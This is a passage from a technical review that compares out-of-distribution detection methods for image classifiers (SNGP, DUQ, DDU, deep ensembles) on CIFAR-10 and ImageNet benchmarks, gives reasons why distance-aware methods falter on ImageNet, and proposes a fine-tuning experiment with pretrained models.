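| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
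| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DUQ and SNGP did worse than the ordinary network wherever the benchmark tested them. DDU helped on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it helped slightly with far OOD data but did much worse than the ordinary network on near OOD data. The benchmark still recommends DDU to practitioners as an efficient alternative to ensembles, but the near-OOD results don't support that recommendation for ImageNet.

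The density estimate may be at fault here rather than the constraint. DDU needs a covariance matrix for each class, and ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training images per class are too few to measure variation in every direction across the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class, and a ResNet-18 has only 512 features. SNGP's problem is that its limit of 6 is far too high to guarantee a lower bound. Adding the limit during fine-tuning may also have disturbed weights that were already good, since SNGP was worse than the ordinary network at detecting its own likely errors on ImageNet.

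Some newer work constrains only part of the model. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds two spectrally normalised Bayesian layers on top of a pretrained vision transformer. This limits how sharply the final layers' outputs can change as the features change, but the added layers cannot distinguish two images if the transformer gives them the same features. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead builds both bounds into the network itself. It tested this design in place of DUQ's gradient penalty on the two moons dataset, which is much easier than photographs.

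So there is no good evidence yet that the constraint still helps when a strong pretrained model is available. The ResNet-50 in *probly* is an old design pretrained on the same ImageNet images, so we can't infer much from it about models with broad pretraining. Barkley and colleagues detected near-OOD inputs well using frozen DINOv3 features without an added distance constraint, so there may be less for a constraint to improve. A direct test would fine-tune one such model with and without spectral normalisation and apply the same detection score to both versions.
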